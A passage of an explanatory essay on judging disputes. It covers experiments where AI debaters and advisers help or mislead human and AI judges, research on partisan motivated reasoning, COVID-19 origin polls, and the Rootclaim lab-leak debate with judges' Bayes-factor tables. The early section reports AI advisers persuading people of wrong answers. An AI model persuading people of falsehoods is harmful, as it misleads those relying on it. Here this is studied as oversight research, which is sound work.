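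In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants, and listeners were about 90% confident on average. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they were right and 33% of the time when they were wrong, a truth advantage of 32 points. AI advisers succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, an advantage of 15 points. The AI advisers were more persuasive, but their success was weaker evidence that they were right, with a Bayes factor of about 1.2 compared with about 2 for the human advisers. The difference between the two truth advantages could still be due to chance, and the human advisers were ordinary people; nobody had checked whether they had debating experience.

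The human advisers' success also depended on whether they had got the question right themselves. When they had to argue against their original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their original answer, they succeeded 56% of the time if it was true and 43% if it was false. The groups were small, but it makes sense that people would defend a falsehood badly when they know it is false, and nearly as well as people defending the truth when they sincerely believe it.

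Human advisers said something false in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the right answer. One wrote that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall.

### Judges who start with the wrong answer

The early experiments used obscure science fiction stories, which judges had no strong views about, so they couldn't show whether debate changes the minds of people who do have strong views. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They recruited both people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and sceptics to judge factual claims about it that had known answers. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two AI models, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard a single AI advocate. Debate helped judges with mainstream beliefs most, although it also made the sceptics less overconfident.

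Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, made sure about half their judges began with a mistaken belief. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed would probably also believe that US policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debated points like this in three short speeches each.

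The human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Judges who questioned a single advocate went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is unlikely to be chance, but the debate group had more room to improve because it happened to start lower. The percentages imply that the debate group had only about 90 people, and its final score is not reliably higher than the other group's, or even than 50%. This is decent evidence that debate helps people correct mistakes, but it doesn't show that they end up with very accurate beliefs.

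The AI judges were less consistent. Without special instructions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. In other trials, the researchers instructed the judges to hold a true or false belief about the subject. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when its belief was true and less accurate when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its false beliefs, which raised its accuracy in those cases from 4% to 20%.

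Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The stronger AI judges probably knew most of the facts already, whereas the people didn't. This fits the small benefit that Kenton and colleagues found when they hid no text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Ethan Elasky and colleagues similarly propose that debate helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone. Their results are consistent with this, though the critics and judges in their cleanest test were very similar models. The idea doesn't explain why Gemma got so much worse. Gemma may have been too weak to follow the arguments.

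### Disputes without an answer key

Khan and colleagues found 88% accuracy, which gives a Bayes factor of about 7, but it would be a mistake to apply that figure to the winner of a public debate. In their experiment, one of two answers had to be right, both debaters had read the passage that settled it, and the judge knew which quotations were genuine. In a scientific dispute such as the one over the origin of COVID-19, nobody can look up the right answer, the decisive evidence may be missing, and both sides may be wrong.

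The human judges in the two experiments on scientific claims are a closer match. They were right 58% and 70% of the time after a debate, which would give Bayes factors of about 1.4 and 2.3. Even these are probably too high, because they include whatever the judges already knew and because the AI debaters had very likely come across the answers in training.

Another difference is that in most of the experiments, the debater with the wrong answer knew it was wrong, whereas in a real dispute both sides usually believe what they are saying. Evidence from the advisers in the experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that sincere belief makes the wrong side considerably more convincing. A public debater's apparent sincerity is therefore very little evidence that they are right.

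People also can't learn whom to trust if they never find out the right answer. When Jones and colleagues told participants the answer after each conversation, an AI adviser that had been wrong four times in a row succeeded 61% of the time on the next question, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. When the researchers withheld the answers, the figures were 89% and 90%. An expert in a long scientific dispute could therefore be wrong for years without losing credibility with the public.

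The experiments still offer some advice about how to run a debate. In most of them, judges did better with two opposed advocates than with one, although two were no better than one when GPT-4 supplied the arguments in 2023 or when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge in 2026. Organisers can make sure each side has an advocate even when nobody knows the answer. They can also have someone check every quotation and figure, and let the judges look at the sources themselves. A written case from each side may be nearly as useful as a live exchange, especially if the judges are capable and have time to read.

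Having several judges decide independently also seems to work better than having them talk until they agree. When Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and took a majority vote, the groups were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Discussing the question after the debate made no difference to other judges' accuracy. But majority voting can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share, and it didn't reliably help AI judges that were copies of the same model.

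Organisers could test their judges as the experimenters did. Before the main debate, the same debaters could argue perhaps ten related questions in front of the same judges, all with answers that specialists know but the judges don't. If the judges got only six right, their verdict on the main, unsettled question should carry little weight. Ten questions would give only a rough idea of their accuracy, and the unsettled question would probably be harder than any of them.

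## What happens when the public splits into teams over a scientific question?

The judges in most of those experiments had no reason to want one answer to win. Members of the public often do, because their friends, colleagues and preferred politicians have already taken a side. They also keep that side for years, whereas a tournament debater can be assigned a new one the same day.

### Arguments as soldiers

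Yudkowsky writes in *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) that "arguments are soldiers" once people take sides. They feel bound to support every argument for their side and attack every argument against it, because doing anything else feels like betrayal.

Suppose a supporter of gun control notices that her side's favourite statistic comes from a badly run survey. In a joint inquiry, she would mention it and the group would drop the statistic. In a political argument, if she admits the flaw, her opponents will quote her and her friends may wonder whose side she is on. She risks losing those friends, whereas a debater who concedes a point risks losing a round. So she keeps quiet, and the bad statistic stays in use. Somebody on the other side is probably doing the same.

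Yudkowsky thinks this happens even to scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work. He attributes it to evolution, since being on the wrong side of a political argument could get our ancestors killed. He treats this explanation as obvious and offers no evidence for it, but his description could be accurate even if the explanation is wrong.

### Questions of fact and questions of policy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed shops that could sell products the government had banned. Yudkowsky replied that some poor, badly educated mother of five would buy a sulphuric acid drink for her arthritis and die. In *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* (2007), he recalls his surprise that people took this as an argument for regulation. He had only meant to predict one effect of the shops. Someone could accept the prediction and still support the shops, because they value individual liberty or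 think officials ban too much.

A policy has many effects, and there is no reason to expect them all to be good or all bad. Someone who can't name a single drawback of a policy he supports has probably stopped looking. But a question of fact has one true answer, and the evidence should favour that answer overall. Yudkowsky's example is whether life on earth arose by natural selection, a question on which nobody should expect the evidence to be evenly balanced.

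But even on a question of fact, some of the evidence will usually point to the wrong answer. In the earlier example with twenty weak pieces of evidence, eight typically did. So a person who is right should still expect to concede several points. Someone who never concedes any is probably judging arguments by which side they help.

Public disputes often mix questions of fact, such as whether the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory, with questions of policy, such as whether governments should restrict risky research on viruses. A leak would strengthen the case for restrictions, but someone who thinks a natural origin is more likely could still want them, since a different virus might escape in the future. Once the parties have taken sides on the policy, though, anyone who doubts the leak sounds like an opponent of the restrictions, and people start defending a claim about the virus's origin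 because of the policy they want.

Yudkowsky also warns against the habit of settling halfway between the two most popular positions. Compromising this way is particularly unwise on a question of fact, because the parties' positions have no effect on what is true.

### Following the party

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen, a psychologist then at Yale, tested how far people will follow their party. He gave liberal and conservative students a made-up newspaper report about a welfare policy. Some read about a generous policy that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, housing subsidies and a guaranteed job at the end. Others read about a harsh one that paid $250 a month and stopped for good after 18 months. Both policies were more extreme than almost any real American programme.

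The report also told students either that 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the policy, or the reverse. Students then rated the policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Their average ratings were as follows.

| Policy | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats support it | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Harsh, Democrats support it | 5.7 | 3.0 |
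| Generous, Republicans support it | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Harsh, Republicans support it | 2.6 | 4.9 |

Liberals preferred a harsh welfare policy backed by Democrats to a generous one backed by Republicans, and conservatives preferred the generous one. In a second experiment, liberals who weren't told the parties' positions preferred the generous policy, by 4.8 to 3.3, so they had views of their own about welfare. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as the others did.

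The students didn't think they had done this. When asked what had shaped their opinion, they gave high ratings to the details of the policy and their own philosophy of government, and a low rating to what Democrats or Republicans believed. But they expected other people, especially their opponents, to follow a party. Participants in the mock trials made the same mistake when they expected bias in the other side but not in themselves.

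The first experiment used only 72 students, about nine for each number in the table, and Cohen had picked them for their strong views. The exact figures are therefore not very reliable, but the pattern is too large to be explained by chance. Cohen found the same pattern in later experiments, including one with conservative students who saw both policies side by side. Students who learned the parties' positions said they had read the report as carefully as those who didn't, and they remembered about as many details. So the effect doesn't seem to come from students skimming the report for the party label.

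Support for a welfare policy is partly a matter of values, so it makes sense to consult people who share one's own. But Cohen's last experiment suggested that the party's position also changed students' factual assumptions about the policy. This effect matters more in scientific disputes, where the sides disagree about what happened.

More recent work suggests that party influence has limits. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway found that people relied less on their party's position when they had clear information about the policy. Encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. Cohen's students had plenty of detail about the policy but followed their party anyway, so information evidently doesn't always have this effect.

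### The skin cream and the gun ban

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for public disputes about science against each other. A common one is that most people understand science badly, in which case the people who are best at reasoning with numbers should disagree least. The other is identity-protective reasoning.

One citizen's belief about, say, climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, so being wrong does her no harm. But if she disagrees with her friends and neighbours on an issue they treat as a test of loyalty, she may lose their trust and perhaps some business. So it makes sense for her, as an individual, to interpret evidence in a way that keeps her in agreement with them. If everybody does this, the country takes much longer to agree on facts that everybody needs.

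On this account, people who are good with numbers have as much reason as anyone else to agree with their group, and they are better at finding support for its views. Those in opposing groups should therefore disagree with each other at least as much as other people do.

In spring 2013 the researchers gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant then saw the results of one made-up study. For some it was a trial of a cream for skin rashes:

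| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. The patients who used the cream did worse. Of the 298 who used it, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't (84%). Most people conclude that the cream works, because 223 is much larger than 107 and also larger than 75, the number of cream users who got worse. But far more patients used the cream than didn't, so the two groups have to be compared by the proportion who got better.

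Other participants saw the same four numbers in a study of cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and 16% of those without one, so the figures support the ban, although at first they seem to count against it. For both the cream and the ban, the researchers showed half the participants a version with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer. They could then compare how people with the same politics interpreted the same numbers when the correct answer suited their party and when it didn't.

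The problem was hard, and 59% of participants got it wrong. When it was about the skin cream, participants' politics made no difference and numeracy helped a lot. About 75% of people in the top tenth for numeracy got that version right, but only 57% of the top tenth got the gun ban version right.

The next table shows how much numeracy helped people with the gun-ban problem. Each figure is the estimated advantage, in percentage points, of someone who got seven questions right on the numeracy test over someone with the same politics who got three right. Margins of error are in brackets.

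| | Correct answer suits their politics | Correct answer goes against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

Kahan and colleagues think people stopped at the tempting answer if they liked it and looked again if they didn't. Looking again helped only those good enough with numbers to find the right answer. As a result, the most numerate people were the most divided. Among those with seven right answers on the test, people whose politics suited the correct reading were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose politics conflicted with it. Among those with three right answers, the difference was 25 percentage points.

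This striking result suggested that teaching people statistics might make political disputes worse. But the estimates are imprecise: the difference between 45 and 25 points has a margin of error of 16 points, so the extra division among numerate people could have been as small as 4 points. The study needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the result.

### What failed to replicate

Other researchers soon tried to repeat the experiment. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman reported that people did interpret political data in a biased way, but that more numerate people were no more biased than the rest. A 2017 guest post for Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, examined whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that such failures to replicate might come from small samples of people unlike typical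 Americans.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to answer that objection. They used a high-quality representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original study, and one of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the sample was suitable. They also preregistered the study, publishing their plan before they saw the results. Participants saw the same four numbers, but the made-up study was about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

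People were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, and numeracy helped by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, politics made a difference of about 19 points among the less numerate half of participants and 2 points among the more numerate half. This contrast between the halves could be due to chance.

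Stagnaro and colleagues also list earlier attempts to reproduce the numeracy effect. One independent team, in Australia, had succeeded, while six had failed and three had mixed results. It now seems unlikely that being good with numbers generally makes people more partisan. The simpler finding, that people misread data more often when the correct reading goes against their politics, has held up much better. That effect also looks smaller than in 2013, although the two teams calculated it differently.

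In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), Shuyuan Yu and John Opfer made the puzzle easier by drawing each row of the table as a line of the same length, with one colour for the increases and another for the decreases, so that people could compare the proportions by eye. Accuracy was 75% higher than with the table, and the lines helped about equally whether or not people would welcome the answer. This suggests that many of the mistakes people make with political data are ordinary mistakes with fractions.

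Yu and Opfer found that more numerate people were more biased towards what they already believed about gun control, but no more biased towards their party's position. This is weaker evidence than the large replication, because the 1,000 participants came from a website for paid online tasks, and the researchers preregistered the study only after analysing data from 429 of them. But it points to the main objection to this line of research.

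### Disagreement without bias

Democrats and Republicans have read different newspapers and heard different statistics, so they start with different beliefs about whether gun bans work. When they react differently to the same study, the cause could be party loyalty or these earlier beliefs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the standard experiments often can't separate the two.

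People's earlier beliefs should affect how they react to new evidence. Someone who reads that a homeopathic remedy cured cancer should suspect a mistake in the study and trust it less than a study of penicillin. Similarly, someone with good reasons to think that gun bans reduce crime should be surprised by a table that seems to show the opposite, and should check it. She has less reason to check a table that seems to show what she expected. She could therefore produce exactly the pattern that Kahan and colleagues found even if she didn't care what her friends think.

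Kahan and colleagues' own results offer some support for this. A person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 points more likely to get the gun problem right when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. The researchers suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected the ban not to work. If so, expectations alone made about as much difference as the 25-point gap between less numerate partisans.

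This doesn't fully excuse the participants. They only had to say what the table showed, not whether they believed it, and a person can read a table correctly and still decide that the study must be wrong. But failing to check an unsurprising result is a different fault from protecting one's standing in a group, and it needs a different remedy.

Differences in trust can lead people to disagree even when they all reason correctly. Suppose three people each think a virus is 50% likely to have a natural origin, and then a health agency announces that it came from animals.

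- Anna trusts the agency. She thinks it would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if the virus had leaked from a laboratory. The announcement has a Bayes factor of 3 for her, and she moves to 75%.
- Ben thinks the agency would say this 90% of the time whatever had happened. His Bayes factor is 1, and he stays at 50%.
- Carl thinks an agency with a leak to hide would be especially keen to blame animals. He thinks it would say this 90% of the time after a leak and 60% of the time otherwise, so he falls to 40%.

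All three heard the same announcement and did the arithmetic correctly, but they now disagree. An observer who saw only their final answers might conclude that Carl was ignoring the evidence.

However, Carl's distrust may be reasonable if the agency has misled people before. If he distrusts the agency only because his party does, then loyalty has still affected his conclusion, by affecting whom he trusts. So showing that people's beliefs follow from their trust in different sources doesn't show that they are unbiased. We would also need to know whether they stopped trusting a source when it turned out to be wrong.

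Cohen's welfare experiment has the same ambiguity. A liberal who supports a harsh policy after hearing that nearly every House Democrat supports it may be following her team, or she may reason that people who share her values have studied the policy closely and must know something the newspaper left out.

### How to tell the two apart

In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand describe several faults in earlier experiments. Researchers tended to measure people's political identity but not their beliefs about the topic. They didn't calculate what an unbiased person would have concluded from the same information. They also tended to record how people judged new information, which doesn't show how much their beliefs changed.

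The first fault is fairly easy to fix. Stagnaro and colleagues asked people's opinions about gun control before showing them the table. Controlling for those opinions reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, while agreement with earlier beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. This is decent evidence that loyalty, or something close to it, has some effect of its own. But a few survey questions can't capture everything a person believes about gun control, and the influence of any beliefs they miss would still look like an effect of party.

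The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment in which earlier beliefs should make no difference. Participants first answer a factual question on a political topic with a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then get a message saying that the true answer is higher or lower than their number. The message comes from a source picked at random from two, one that always tells the truth and one that always lies. Participants then estimate how likely it is that their message came from the truthful source.

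Suppose the message is "higher". By the participant's own estimate, the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower, so a truthful source and a lying source would each send this message half the time. The Bayes factor is 1, so she should put the chance that the source is truthful at 50%, whatever she believed about the topic and however strongly. Thaler found that people rated this chance higher when the message suited their party. Neither their earlier beliefs nor the source's reputation can easily explain this, so it is some of the best evidence that people lean towards the conclusions they want.

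Researchers can also rule out earlier beliefs as an explanation by assigning people to sides at random, as in the tournament experiments on self-persuasion. But they can't randomly assign someone to be a Republican for 20 years, so these experiments measure only the effects of sides people have just been given.

This work supports a moderate version of the theory of identity-protective reasoning. People favour conclusions that suit their party, but probably not enough to explain most of the disagreement between the parties. Much of that disagreement may come from what people have heard and whom they trust.

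### Republicans, Democrats and the laboratory

Most scientific questions never divide the political parties. Kahan and colleagues point out that Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook looked for controversial topics that seemed likely to divide people by ideology, but found very little partisan disagreement on many of them. The origin of COVID-19 is an exception, and polls over several years show how the division changed.

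| Date and pollster | What people said they believed | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020, Pew Research Center | Someone made the virus in a laboratory | 37% | 21% | 16 points |
| Mid-2021, Politico and Harvard | The virus leaked from a laboratory | 59% | 52% | 7 points |
| Early 2023, The Economist and YouGov | It is definitely or probably true that the virus came from a laboratory in China | 85% | 53% | 32 points |
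| A later poll | The virus came from a laboratory | 81% | 40% | 41 points |

The gap between the parties shrank by about half and then grew to more than twice its original size. Any explanation has to allow for differences between the polls' questions. Pew asked in 2020 whether the virus had come about naturally or whether someone had made it in a laboratory, deliberately or by accident. A person who thought researchers had collected a natural virus from bats and let it escape could reasonably have answered "naturally". The same person would have chosen the laboratory in 2021 without changing her mind. So the rise between the first two polls, of 22 points for Republicans and 31 for Democrats, probably overstates how many people changed their minds.

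The 2023 question may also have raised the figures, because people tend to agree that a single statement is "probably true" more readily than they pick it from a list of alternatives. This might explain some of the Republican rise. The Democratic figures hardly moved, which is more interesting if the question did push answers upward.

Chance can also easily throw off the estimated gap by 8 points in either direction when a poll includes about 300 people from each party. A measured gap of 7 points could then mean a true gap of anywhere from 0 to 15 points, so the gap may have barely closed in 2021. Chance can't plausibly explain the gaps of 32 and 41 points.

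In mid-2021 polls, majorities of both parties chose a laboratory as the origin of COVID-19, so the divide between Republicans and Democrats on this question isn't a permanent difference in how they think about science. Democrats had moved a long way towards an idea that many of them had associated with Donald Trump, who said in late April 2020 that he had seen evidence for it. That shift is hard to explain if people simply stick to their team's original position.

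But the team's position can change. In May 2021 Joe Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to investigate both a laboratory accident and a natural origin. A Democrat might have taken this as evidence for a laboratory accident, since a president who gets secret briefings evidently considered the idea worth investigating. Or she might have felt that she could now say it without sounding like a Trump supporter. The Democratic figure would rise in either case, so the rise doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

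The reopening is just as hard to interpret. Between mid-2021 and early 2023, the Republican figure rose by 26 points and the Democratic one by one point. We would expect both figures to move if everyone had heard the same news and trusted the same people, but Republicans and Democrats largely follow different news outlets and, like Anna and Carl, may trust different officials. The gap could have grown because of party loyalty, different information, or a 2023 question that suited Republicans who were already suspicious of China.

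Polls can also misrepresent how much people's beliefs changed, because they count how many people choose each answer. Suppose a third of Democrats thought a laboratory origin was 45% likely, and a news story moved them to 55%. The share who picked the laboratory would rise by 33 points, although nobody's confidence had moved by more than 10 points. The same story might hardly affect the Republican figure if most Republicans were already well above or well below 50%. Fairly weak evidence can therefore cause a large change in a poll, and two groups that react identically to the news can show very different changes.

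None of this is evidence of where the virus came from. The parties' agreement in 2021 would be good evidence only if they had reached it independently by examining the facts, but most people were relying on the same few reports. The later gap also doesn't mean that the party further from the truth was more biased, because people can reach the right answer out of loyalty, and careful thinkers can still be mistaken.

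Better polling could answer some of these questions. A pollster could interview the same people every six months, using the same wording, and ask how likely they think each origin is, from 0 to 100. The pollster could also ask what evidence they have heard and how much they trust the agencies and scientists who reported it. If Republicans and Democrats had heard the same evidence and trusted the same sources, but their estimates still moved apart, party loyalty would be a much more likely explanation.

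## What did the $100,000 debate on the origin of COVID-19 settle?

Saar Wilf and Peter Miller each staked $100,000 on a debate about where the COVID-19 virus came from. Wilf argued for a lab leak and Miller for a natural origin. Both judges decided for Miller, which settled the bet. The debaters and judges also gave numerical estimates of the strength of the evidence, so outsiders can see which disagreements mattered most.

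### The challenge

Wilf is a technology entrepreneur who sold a fraud-detection company to PayPal for $169 million in 2008. Since 2016 he has run Rootclaim, a project that tries to answer disputed questions by giving each piece of evidence a Bayes factor and multiplying the factors. To estimate whether Vladimir Putin has cancer, for example, Rootclaim started from the share of Russian men in their sixties who have it, about 14%. It lowered the figure because he lives healthily and has kept his hair, raised it because his face has swollen, and after several more steps ended up back at 14%.

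Wilf offered a $100,000 bet to anyone who disputed one of Rootclaim's conclusions, including its conclusion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Miller, who describes himself as a physics student, programmer and mountaineer, accepted. He had started reading about the virus's origin after a relative took up the lab leak theory. He says he began somewhere between neutral and sympathetic to the theory and ended up more than 90% sure that it was false. The stake was a large part of what he owned, and he had never debated before. He thought a fair judge would side with him 80% of the time, so if the two judges' mistakes were independent, his chance of losing both was 20% of 20%, or 4%.

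The debaters agreed on two judges. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a Stanford doctorate and a background in bacteriology and immunology. Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with an MIT doctorate and experience in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, most of it spent checking the debaters' claims and writing a decision. Each could name a winner or declare a draw.

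The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes and how to weigh the evidence. In each, both sides had an hour and a half to present, followed by three hours of questions. The debaters shared their slides ten days beforehand and answered written questions two days before. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, took Wilf's place for the session on genetics.

### The market

The Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan sold live wild mammals as well as fish. The first five patients doctors identified were all connected to it, as were about half of the first forty. Swabs from the market tested positive most often around the stalls that sold wildlife, including raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus and pass it on. A virologist who visited in 2014 had photographed the raccoon dogs as an example of how a pandemic might start. Miller argued that we should expect all this if an animal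 infected people at the market. If the virus had escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, about six miles away, the first patients could have turned up anywhere in a city of 12 million.

Wilf thought an infected laboratory worker had started a chain of cases that went unnoticed until someone carried the virus into a crowded, badly ventilated market. Doctors then looked for patients with a market connection and missed the others. Nobody found an infected animal at the market. Later, when China had almost no COVID-19, several new outbreaks began in seafood markets, including one in Beijing that had no raccoon dogs. Wilf concluded that the virus spreads easily in seafood markets, wherever it comes from.

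Miller replied that the authorities began looking for market connections only on 30 December, after the earliest patients had fallen ill. He said the Beijing outbreak came from imported frozen fish. He also argued that the virus could not have been spreading for long. Cases doubled about every three and a half days, so an outbreak that started four weeks earlier would have doubled eight more times and been 256 times as large.

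That still leaves room for a small outbreak before the one at the market. Scott Alexander, who held the stakes for the two men and wrote a long account of the debate, addresses this in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. He asks why, if the first infected market vendor was the thirtieth person to catch the virus, none of the earlier 29 started a visible cluster in their families, workplaces or favourite restaurants. This seems a strong argument, although one person in 30 can infect far more people than the rest do.

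Alexander also cites tests of blood from 30,000 donors in Wuhan in autumn 2019, which found no sign of the virus. The donors were about one in 400 of the city's population, so the tests would probably have detected an outbreak of several thousand people but missed one of only 30 people.

Both sides also drew on the two slightly different forms of the early virus, A and B. Form A is closer to the bat viruses, but all the known market patients had form B. Deigin inferred that the virus had been spreading elsewhere before it reached the market. Miller thought two infected animals had each passed on a different form, a few days apart. He pointed out that the first patients with form A lived near the market, and that one swab from the market contained form A.

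### The furin cleavage site

Before the COVID-19 virus can infect a cell, its spike protein must be cut in two. Furin, an enzyme in human airways, can cut it at a stretch called the furin cleavage site. None of the virus's known close relatives has this site. At this point, the COVID-19 virus has twelve genetic letters in a row that the most similar bat virus, BANAL-52, lacks.

Deigin argued that scientists had inserted the extra genetic letters. In 2018 the Wuhan institute and American colleagues had applied for a grant, in a proposal called DEFUSE, to collect bat coronaviruses and add furin cleavage sites to them. The inserted letters also encode arginine, one of the protein's building blocks, twice in a row, both times in a form that is common in animals but unusual in viruses.

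Miller replied that the funder had rejected the application, and that the application assigned the engineering to a laboratory in North Carolina. The Wuhan institute regularly published lists of its viruses, and none of the listed viruses was close enough to turn into the COVID-19 virus. Scientists found BANAL-52 only after the pandemic had begun. The site also looked like poor engineering, because scientists normally use a simpler sequence that works better, and the insertion falls awkwardly across the three-letter units in which genes are written. Natural coronaviruses sometimes gain insertions of this length, and if the virus had picked up a scrap of its host's genes, that would explain the insertion's sequence.

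Deigin answered that laboratories often have viruses they have not yet written up, and that researchers might have chosen an odd site on purpose to see how natural sites work. Both suggestions are hard to test without the institute's records.

Miller did worse on the simpler question of why the pandemic started in Wuhan. Several Chinese cities have high-security laboratories, but none of the others did nearly as much research on coronaviruses. Wilf estimated that only about 1.5% of natural pandemics of this kind would start in Wuhan. Miller put the figure at 3%, and perhaps as high as 10% because Wuhan is a centre of the wildlife trade. On any of these figures, it would be a coincidence for a natural pandemic to start in the same city as that research.

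### How a judge did the sum

Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before he attempted a calculation, and he doubted that a calculation was an appropriate way to decide. Van Treuren wrote about 10,000 words. He reached a conclusion by ordinary reasoning, did the calculation separately, and was relieved when the two results agreed. He thought the numbers made his reasoning easier to inspect but no more objective.

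Alexander put both judges' figures into a common format. Stansifer's starting odds apply only if the Wuhan institute was working on this virus, and later steps correct for the chance that it wasn't.

| Step | Effect on the odds of a lab leak | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | – | 128 to 1 for a lab leak |
| First known cases were at the market | Divide by 2,000 | 16 to 1 for natural origin |
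| New furin cleavage site | Multiply by 20 | 1.3 to 1 for a lab leak |
| Virus binds well to human cells | Multiply by 2 | 2.6 to 1 for a lab leak |
| Institute may not have done this kind of work | Multiply by 0.06 | 6.5 to 1 for natural origin |
| It needed a suitable virus to start from | Multiply by 0.5 | 13 to 1 for natural origin |
| It needed the tools to engineer that virus | Multiply by 0.2 | 65 to 1 for natural origin |
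| It had to grow the result successfully | Multiply by 0.5 | 130 to 1 for natural origin |
| China had to hide the evidence this well | Multiply by 0.1 | 1,300 to 1 for natural origin |

The market has by far the largest effect. Van Treuren gave it a factor of 1,000. He also gave a lot of weight to the lack of a known starting virus and to the odd design of the furin site.

Alexander and another viewer, Daniel Filan, also made estimates. The next table compares all six. Its last column shows each person's estimate with only the figure for the early market cases changed to Wilf's.

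| | Early market cases favour natural origin by | Final odds | Final odds with Wilf's market figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 4,000 to 1 | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for natural origin | 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for natural origin |
| Stansifer | 2,000 to 1 | 1,300 to 1 for natural origin | 1.3 to 1 for natural origin |
| Van Treuren | 1,000 to 1 | 285 to 1 for natural origin | 1.8 to 1 for a lab leak |
| Filan | 330 to 1 | 25 to 1 for natural origin | 6.6 to 1 for a lab leak |
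| Alexander | 500 to 1 | 17 to 1 for natural origin | 15 to 1 for a lab leak |
| Wilf | 2 to 1 | 530 to 1 for a lab leak | Unchanged |

For everyone except Miller, nearly all of the confidence in a natural origin depends on the market evidence. If they had used Wilf's figure for that evidence, the two judges would have been close to undecided, and Alexander and Filan would have favoured a lab leak.

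### One in 10,000

Miller argued that about one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked as a vendor at the market, so if a leaked virus was equally likely to show up first in anyone in the city, there was about a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would be a vendor.

Wilf had two good objections. First, to get a Bayes factor, we have to divide 1 in 10,000 by the chance of seeing the same thing under a natural origin. An animal could have infected people at a farm, a restaurant or another market instead. Wilf put the chance that it would happen at this sort of market below 3%, and he thought a leaked virus had at least a 1% chance of first being noticed there, because the market was so busy. His two figures imply a factor of no more than about 3. Alexander put the chance under a natural origin at 25%, which reduced his own factor from 10,000 to 2,500. He then divided by five to allow for his own mistakes,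 which gave 500.

Second, Wilf argued that such an extreme figure leaves out the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. A DNA test may match an innocent person only once in a billion times, but laboratories mix up samples far more often. Suppose a judge is 95% sure of Miller's reasoning, and thinks that if it is wrong, a leaked virus would have had a 5% chance of first appearing at the market. The overall chance of a leaked virus first appearing there is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 1 in 400, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that Miller's reasoning is wrong.

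Wilf had made this allowance in his own estimates. He thought he could have argued that the furin site had a one-in-a-million chance of arising naturally, but he gave it a factor of only about 20, or 30 in another version. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complains that when the judges could not decide between the two sides, they ended up roughly averaging a cautious number and an extreme one. If two equally strong pieces of evidence point in opposite directions, and one side claims a factor of 10,000 for its piece while the other claims only 20, combining them gives odds of 500 to 1 for the side that claimed more.

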